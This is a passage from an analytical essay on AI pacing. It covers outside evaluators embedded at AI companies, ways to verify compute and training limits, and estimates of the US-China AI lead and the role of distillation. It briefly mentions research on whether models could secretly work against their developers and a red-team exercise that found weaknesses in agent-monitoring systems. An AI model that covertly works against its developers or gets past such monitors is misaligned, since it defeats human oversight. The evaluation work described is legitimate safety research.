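| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
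| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | One run; narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first; cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

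Mowshowitz welcomes the work but says it does not fulfil Altman's promise. The assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and the company limits whom they can talk to. None of the four assignments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. They also would not let an assessor confirm that OpenAI had paused training, or for how long.

### What METR has been able to confirm

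METR was examining AI companies before any of them embedded METR staff. In March 2026 one of its researchers spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. METR's *Updates* page lists a similar exercise at OpenAI, published in October. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research and said it expected the company to revise its public risk report. Outsiders can therefore find faults and get a company to correct its claims.

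METR's report of 5 November shows that what outsiders can check depends heavily on redactions. Its researchers had spent about eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of the evidence it saw. This evidence included test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, staff surveys and records of what AI agents had contributed. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees on a range of topics, but not the most sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information.

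METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed is based on this evidence. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. It then gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say that evidence had been removed and which findings depended on it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR admitted the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal.

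Redactions mattered much less in an earlier METR exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from the exceptions it notes, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The November study examined the sources of a company's progress, which are what the company least wants competitors to know.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that the November study was separate from the embedded team's work. Anthropic could redact anything in the study's report, whereas the embedded team's terms allow only narrow redactions. If the company keeps to those terms, the team should be able to show more of its evidence. METR's list of publications up to 5 November includes no report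 on whether Anthropic is keeping its pacing commitments.

Even so, the study helped outsiders judge whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which they could not have done from the published policy alone. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said that on her reading of both documents, the company had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

### Would Beijing believe METR?

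In The New Indian Express, Sinha objects to Amodei's comparison of AI evaluators to bank supervisors. He writes that a bank examiner works for the supervisor, while the AI company invites the evaluator, issues the badge and keeps some power to redact. He also cites David Sacks, a critic of Amodei's plan, who complains that METR shares investors and staff with Anthropic.

A Chinese official has more reasons for doubt. METR is based in California, and Fudan University describes Anthropic as deeply involved in American national security and defence. Accepting METR's word would mean trusting an American nonprofit's account of evidence removed by an American company. A team inside Anthropic also can't vouch for what happens at other companies or in a secret government laboratory.

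METR's work can still be useful abroad. An evaluator that publishes findings its host dislikes earns some credibility, and METR reported that Anthropic was speeding up while Amodei was calling for everyone to slow down. But a government that fears for its security will probably want evidence it has collected itself.

### What governments could check for themselves

They would have five main ways to get it, and would probably need several of them at once.

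Each government could give the other a list of its large data centres and the chips in each. The other side could compare the list with records of chip production, sales and imports. Missing chips would be grounds for suspicion but not proof of cheating, since smugglers and resellers also make chips disappear from the records. The list would not show what the chips are used for.

Satellites and power monitoring can reveal sites missing from the list, because a large data centre needs cooling equipment, power lines and a lot of building work. If 100,000 chips draw 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling, the site uses 150 megawatts. A government could try to hide the same chips by spreading them over 100 smaller sites, though this would make it harder to train one large model. Power readings can also show that a site has shut down, but they could not confirm a delay like Anthropic's, because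 a company that postpones pretraining can use the same chips for research or to serve customers.

**Chip-based records.** A chip, or a device attached to it, could store a fingerprint of the model at regular intervals during training. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the weights, and it doesn't reveal them. Inspectors would later ask the developer to show which declared training run produced the fingerprints, perhaps by repeating a small part of the run. They wouldn't need to examine every chip. If 1% of the chips in a data centre had worked on a secret run, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. This assumes that nobody has tampered with the records and that the inspectors know about the data centre. China might also suspect that an American chip with a recording device was spying on it.

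Inspectors could count chips, read logs and question staff, much as Soviet and American experts measured explosions at each other's nuclear test sites in 1988. They could check start dates and waiting periods at the sites they visited. But a host could prepare for the visit, and could move software much more easily than a test site.

**Whistleblowers.** Employees may know about a secret project that satellites could not identify. If 200 people work on one, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. But colleagues' decisions are not independent, because they share the same pressures, and employers can deter them from speaking. OpenAI fired three safety researchers over information shared in an outside collaboration, and Mowshowitz thinks this may discourage others, whether or not the company was justified. American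 whistleblowers also have a freer press to go to than Chinese ones, so this method would reveal more about American projects than Chinese ones.

| Method | Limits it could help to enforce | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Declared data centres | A cap on total computing power | Needs an agreement, but no new technology |
| Satellites and power monitoring | A ban on new large sites, or a shutdown of existing ones | Satellites are available now; power readings at the site need the host's consent |
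| Chip-based records | A cap on the size of training runs, or a start date | Would have to withstand tampering by a state; no AI treaty relies on them |
| Inspections | Start dates, waiting periods and safeguards at known sites | Familiar from nuclear treaties, but without agreed procedures for AI |
| Whistleblowers | A ban on secret projects, and rules that depend on what work is for | Possible now, but much less dependable in closed societies |

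Only the last two methods would help much with the 14-day rule. None of the five would help much in verifying human control of a nuclear launch, because the computing involved could be small and the facilities are among the most secret a state has.

### Can anyone count self-improvement?

Sinha objects to a speed limit on recursive self-improvement because nobody can measure it from outside the way satellites count missiles. On this view, states can only limit what they can detect. He recalls that the test ban treaty of 1963 left out underground explosions because other countries could detect explosions in the atmosphere from a distance, but not yet those underground.

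METR's November findings support him on an important point. If faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, a treaty verified only by counting chips would have missed it.

The rate of progress can be estimated from inside a company, but not precisely enough for a treaty. METR put Anthropic's progress on its own index of test results at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If a treaty had limited progress to twice the earlier rate, this estimate could not have shown whether Anthropic was complying. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it might exaggerate the real improvement, and METR warns that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

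Governments could require companies to wait, for example 60 days, before using a new model to help build the next one. This would be easier to verify than a limit on the rate of self-improvement, because inspectors with access to a company's logs could check when the wait began and ended. Companies would look for ways around the rule, perhaps by dividing one big advance among several models that were each too small to trigger the wait, but inspectors could still establish whether a company had waited the required time.

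### The price of openness

McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions by arguing that explaining what drove the speed-up could give others a "roadmap" for going faster. He acknowledged that the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, but the safety concern is real. A rival that learned how Anthropic had doubled its pace might be reassured about the company's honesty, but it might also use the same methods to double its own pace.

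Evaluators also become targets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they got no sensitive information. An organisation that holds secrets from several competing companies is an obvious target for spies, and each new team of inspectors adds another.

Inspectors can reduce the danger of exposing technical details by asking narrower questions. To confirm Anthropic's delay, they would need the planned and actual dates of one training run and enough access to rule out a substitute run. They would not need to publish the model's design or test scores. A rival would learn whether the company had waited, but would still have to trust the inspectors.

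## What the first mover gives up

A rival that has confirmed the first mover's delay may take it as a sign of good faith or use the time to catch up. If the rival uses the time to catch up, the first mover's loss depends on how far ahead it was and how much of the rival's progress came from following the first mover.

### How long the leads are

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single index. American companies have built every model at the top of that index since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

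Britain's AI Security Institute looked at Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. NDTV reports that the leading ones now match closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI finds, using its own index, that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026.

An overall figure can hide large differences between skills. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that a joint American and British assessment found Moonshot's Kimi K3 significantly weaker in cybersecurity than the newest American models. In the view of the newsletter ChinaTalk, China is closest to the United States in agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software largely by itself. This skill matters most for recursive self-improvement.

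Amodei's estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead over Chinese models and a gap of a few months between the leading American companies are one executive's judgement. He can see his own company's unreleased models but not his competitors'. At the low end, Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap with China at two to three months. Bloomberg Intelligence measured the gap in test scores and found a record low of 6% in July (The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*), but converting that percentage into months requires knowing how fast scores are rising.

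Most of these estimates measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes this from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position, which is what a first mover needs to know. The two numbers are the same only if the follower repeats the leader's progress at the leader's speed, and it may not be able to if it was getting help from the leader.

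### Following in the leader's slipstream

In December 2026 ChinaTalk published an analysis of what would happen to Chinese AI if the United States slowed down. It calls the help that followers get "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind another rider. A follower can train on a leader's outputs, copy published methods, wait for training data to get cheaper, or steal secrets.

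Distillation is the best-studied way for a follower to benefit from a leader's work. A company at the frontier has no better model to learn from, so it relies on reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of trial and error. American companies now use more than half their computing power for this and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A follower can skip much of the trial and error by training on a stronger model's answers. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its strongest one, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. The examples came from DeepSeek's own model, so the result shows that distillation works, but not how much Chinese companies have gained from American models.

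The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, has tried to estimate how much Chinese companies gain from distillation. According to ChinaTalk's description of the study, the leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Past trends suggest that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. Based on limited evidence, including DeepSeek's experiments, the institute estimates that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation.

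ChinaTalk combines this with Epoch's measured lag to estimate that if China is about seven months behind with distillation, it would be 13 to 14 months behind without any drafting. The author suspects that China's true dependence is somewhat larger, because distillation is only one form of drafting, and would also add two months to the measured lead, because American companies often use their best models privately for months before release while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

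Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly told journalists that the gap could almost double without distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) is also roughly consistent with the institute's estimate. Its guess is that distillation lets a company do the same work with several times less computing power, and a fourfold saving would be worth 6.5 months at the institute's conversion rate. But these estimates draw on some of the same few experiments. The institute's calculation fits the measured gap, but so would a compute advantage worth ten months with 3.5 of them recovered.

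ChinaTalk cites the AI Futures Project, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment and Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought on ways the United States might slow down, and says nobody had combined their kind of work with the estimates of Chinese dependence. Its own analysis considers two policies. The first restricts what companies can use to build models, such as computing power or AI that automates research. The United States would lose "a chunk" of its lead under this policy, but probably not all of it. The second lets companies keep building but makes them hold finished models back for longer, which would probably preserve the real gap and might even widen it.

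### Cutting computing power

The following arithmetic illustrates the first result using the institute's estimates, but it is not a forecast. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power adds 13 months to the American lead, each halving of American computing power removes 3.25 months, because 16 is four doublings. With half its present computing power, the United States would have an eightfold advantage, which would add 9.75 months. If Chinese companies still recovered 6.5 months by distillation, the American lead would be 3.25 months. With a quarter of its present computing power, the United States would have no lead.

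More generally, if the lead is *L* months and each halving costs *h* months, the lead disappears when computing power falls to 2^(−*L*/*h*) of its original level. Three of the inputs are in serious doubt:

- **The starting lead.** ChinaTalk's extra two months would make it about nine, while Graylin's range has a midpoint of 2.5.
- **The value of computing power.** Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years. Each halving would then cost between 3.6 and 7.2 months.
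- **China's supply.** Remote access to foreign data centres provides nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips a further fifth, according to Institute for Progress figures in Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. If China lost all of both, the American advantage would grow from 16-fold to about 29-fold, adding 2.8 months to the lead.

| What changes | Starting lead (months) | Cost of each halving (months) | American computing power at which the lead disappears |
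|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.5 | 3.25 | 25% of today's |
| Longer lead, counting unreleased models | 9 | 3.25 | 15% |
| Much shorter lead | 2.5 | 3.25 | 59% |
| Computing power matters more | 6.5 | 7.2 | 54% |
| China loses foreign and smuggled computing power | 9.3 | 3.25 | 14% |

A cut of a tenth or a fifth would leave the United States ahead in every row, but a cut of half would remove its lead in the third and fourth rows. The table shows the eventual lead under a lasting cut. A six-week stoppage would lose at most six weeks of progress at the old pace, however valuable the computing power is.

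The table treats drafting as worth a fixed number of months. If Chinese companies instead always recover half of the lead that computing power provides, the United States would still be 3.25 months ahead at a quarter of its present level, and would lose its lead only when the two sides had equal computing power. Drafting probably shrinks as the gap closes, because there is less to copy. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, seems to agree. He banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models, and a Chinese outlet paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude could narrow the gap but would make it hard "to truly surpass" the leader (AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*).

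### Holding finished models back

ChinaTalk's reasoning about release delays depends even more on drafting, in which Chinese developers learn from American models. Suppose drafting saves Chinese developers six months, and American companies delay each new model's release by an extra six months. Chinese developers would then lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap between the two sides' best models may barely change.

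At first, though, customers would see the gap narrow. After a six-month hold, a Chinese model seven months behind the newest American product would be only one month behind, until Chinese developers had used up what they could learn from older American models. The hold would also do little to stop methods from leaking through staff or publications. ChinaTalk does not count the hold as pacing, because companies would keep developing more capable models in private.

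Recent events provide a rough test of whether Chinese companies depend on American outputs. Since the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation harder by hiding their models' reasoning and blocking suspicious accounts. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in the Business Times, Zhipu missed its November target for a new flagship model partly because of these safeguards. Such a delay would be expected if ChinaTalk's argument is right, but the explanation comes from one anonymous source, and large models often run late anyway. Zhipu also released a smaller update in November.

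The safeguards and a release delay keep much of the same data from distillers, so their benefits overlap. Anthropic says early evidence suggests it has cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. If that lasts, delaying releases will deprive Chinese companies of less than ChinaTalk supposes. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its defences. Even when a model's reasoning is hidden, a company that wants to copy its coding skills can still learn from the code it writes and the tools it uses.

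### Where the comfortable estimates could fail

Chinese companies may be better at using scarce chips. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that frontier outputs, though they give a new model a good start, are not the main driver of Chinese progress. Kyle Chan, a Brookings analyst, told a congressional committee that distillation helps only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories have made genuine innovations. If Chinese ingenuity explains the missing 6.5 months, holding back American models would not slow China, and the lead would disappear at a quarter of present computing power, as in the first row of the table.

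Anson Ho of Epoch AI doubts that the side with fewer chips has an advantage in ingenuity. Richer companies can run more experiments, pay researchers more and copy Chinese methods, which are often public. He expects distillation to narrow a tenfold gap in computing power severalfold, but not to close it. His argument seems to apply better to a lasting difference in efficiency than to a single surprise. He does not rule out a discovery on the scale of reasoning models, which could wipe out a lead of a few months.

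According to the institute's figures, doubling Chinese computing power would shorten the American lead by 3.25 months, the same as halving American computing power. Technology consultant Paul Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs (VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026)). In the short term, however, Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power, according to The Business Times.

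Theft could remove a lead much faster than either. A thief who copied a model's weights would have the finished model without months of training. Withholding a model from the public does not protect against this, and it makes theft more attractive because there is no legal way to use the model. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model and build its successor.

The hardest loss to estimate comes from self-improvement. Suppose a leader is six months ahead, and AI doubles each side's speed once it reaches a certain level of capability. By the time the follower reaches that level, the leader will have had six months at double speed and will be ahead by twelve months of progress at the old speed. If the leader waits at that level for three months before using the new AI in research, it will be only six months ahead by the same measure. Each month of waiting reduces its lead by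 two months. Epoch AI notes that companies with more computing power can also run more AI researchers, which could widen the gap even if the difference in chips stayed the same. Restraint at that point gives up much more progress than the length of the wait suggests, though Amodei thinks this is also when restraint matters most.

Even a favourable estimate may not persuade Washington to give up any of its lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington who wanted a longer lead before slowing down how long would be enough. None had a clear answer. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, has said that with a lead of six to nine months "every month counts" (80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*). By that reasoning, nine months is too short, and twelve might be too. Anthropic has argued that stopping chip smuggling and distillation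 might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, without saying how long a lead the United States would need to slow down safely.

### Between American companies

Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead over China and nearly half of a three-month lead over another American company. If Anthropic had made no progress during its delay, two such delays would have used up almost all of a three-month lead. It continued smaller-scale research, so it probably lost less than six weeks.

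Companies also have less room to give up computing power than the United States does. If each halving of research computing power takes 3.25 months off a lead, a company three months ahead of an equally well-equipped rival would lose its lead by giving up 47%, whereas the United States could give up about 75% in the basic example above. The 3.25-month figure comes from a comparison between countries and may not hold between companies, but any company without a large advantage in chips would still have less to spare.

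Drafting reduces the loss much less here, because OpenAI and Google can afford their own reinforcement learning and already have models nearly as good as Anthropic's. If Anthropic keeps a new model private, they can still learn most of the same lessons from their own work. Graylin notes that American companies also distil from one another, so OpenAI and Google would lose something, but hardly enough to make up for the six weeks.

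If rivals overtake the first mover, it can also learn from their work. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several developers built similar ones within months, some with several times less computing power. A company that had paused could copy what its rivals had shown to be possible. It would still have to train a new model, which might take another three months, and it could not learn much from a rival that kept its best work secret.

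### Customers and shareholders

ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose some revenue by slowing down, but not necessarily to Chinese ones. The six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours. If a single American company holds back, its customers can more easily switch to another American company with a similar product.

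Customers may leave quickly. Graylin reports that the most-used model in the coding tool Cursor changed almost every month in 2025. A company that releases a model late can therefore lose a lot of business, but it can also win customers back with a good model. These data come from programmers, who can switch models with little effort. A large company that has built its systems around Claude would find it harder to leave.

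There is hardly any commercial evidence yet on the effects of Anthropic's November announcement. Anthropic announced the delay on 30 November and will not report its December sales until the new year, and a postponed training run affects sales only when the resulting model comes out late. Anthropic also had the highest-scoring public model at about that time, so customers had little reason to leave immediately. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on an index of many tests, against 47 for the best Chinese model. The hold on general release is likely to affect sales sooner than the postponed training run will, once a competitor offers something better.

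Usage figures would show losses earlier than financial accounts do, but the publicly available figures are a poor guide. Chinese models often lead the rankings on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models. As Epoch AI points out, most people who use Claude probably don't do so through OpenRouter, so Anthropic could lose or gain many customers without much change in those rankings.

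Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors at least did not panic. But index funds did some of the buying, and other investors could already have allowed for the delay, which the prospectus had mentioned. Amodei also used the announcement to ask for a law that would slow his competitors, which some buyers may have liked more than they disliked the delay.

Anthropic's measures against distillation, which might cost it 5–7% of revenue according to Hindustan Times, are a better indication of what it will pay to protect its lead. That estimate doesn't measure the cost of a pause, however. Anthropic also expects to gain from the measures by keeping Chinese rivals further behind, while a pause would bring no such gain unless rivals paused too.

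Some forms of pacing could require smaller sacrifices. A report by the Institute for Progress proposes moving computing power and staff from the riskiest automated research to safety work or wider use of existing models. A company that did this could serve more customers while it slowed down. But a rival might reasonably wonder whether the company was restraining itself or had just found a more profitable use for its chips.

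### Paying enough to persuade

A first mover that gives up very little avoids these losses, but rivals learn little from its restraint. Anthropic can repeat its 14-day wait with every new model, since it loses only about two days of research each time if the new model makes researchers 20% faster. A company that expected to keep racing could also accept that loss.

Osgood's method requires a series of steps, and each one uses up some of the first mover's lead. A company three months ahead could pause for six weeks only twice before a third pause put it behind, and a rival that works this out may decide to wait until the company has used up its lead. A company a year ahead could pause eight times, but each pause would use up a smaller share of its lead and so give rivals less reason to believe its restraint is sincere.
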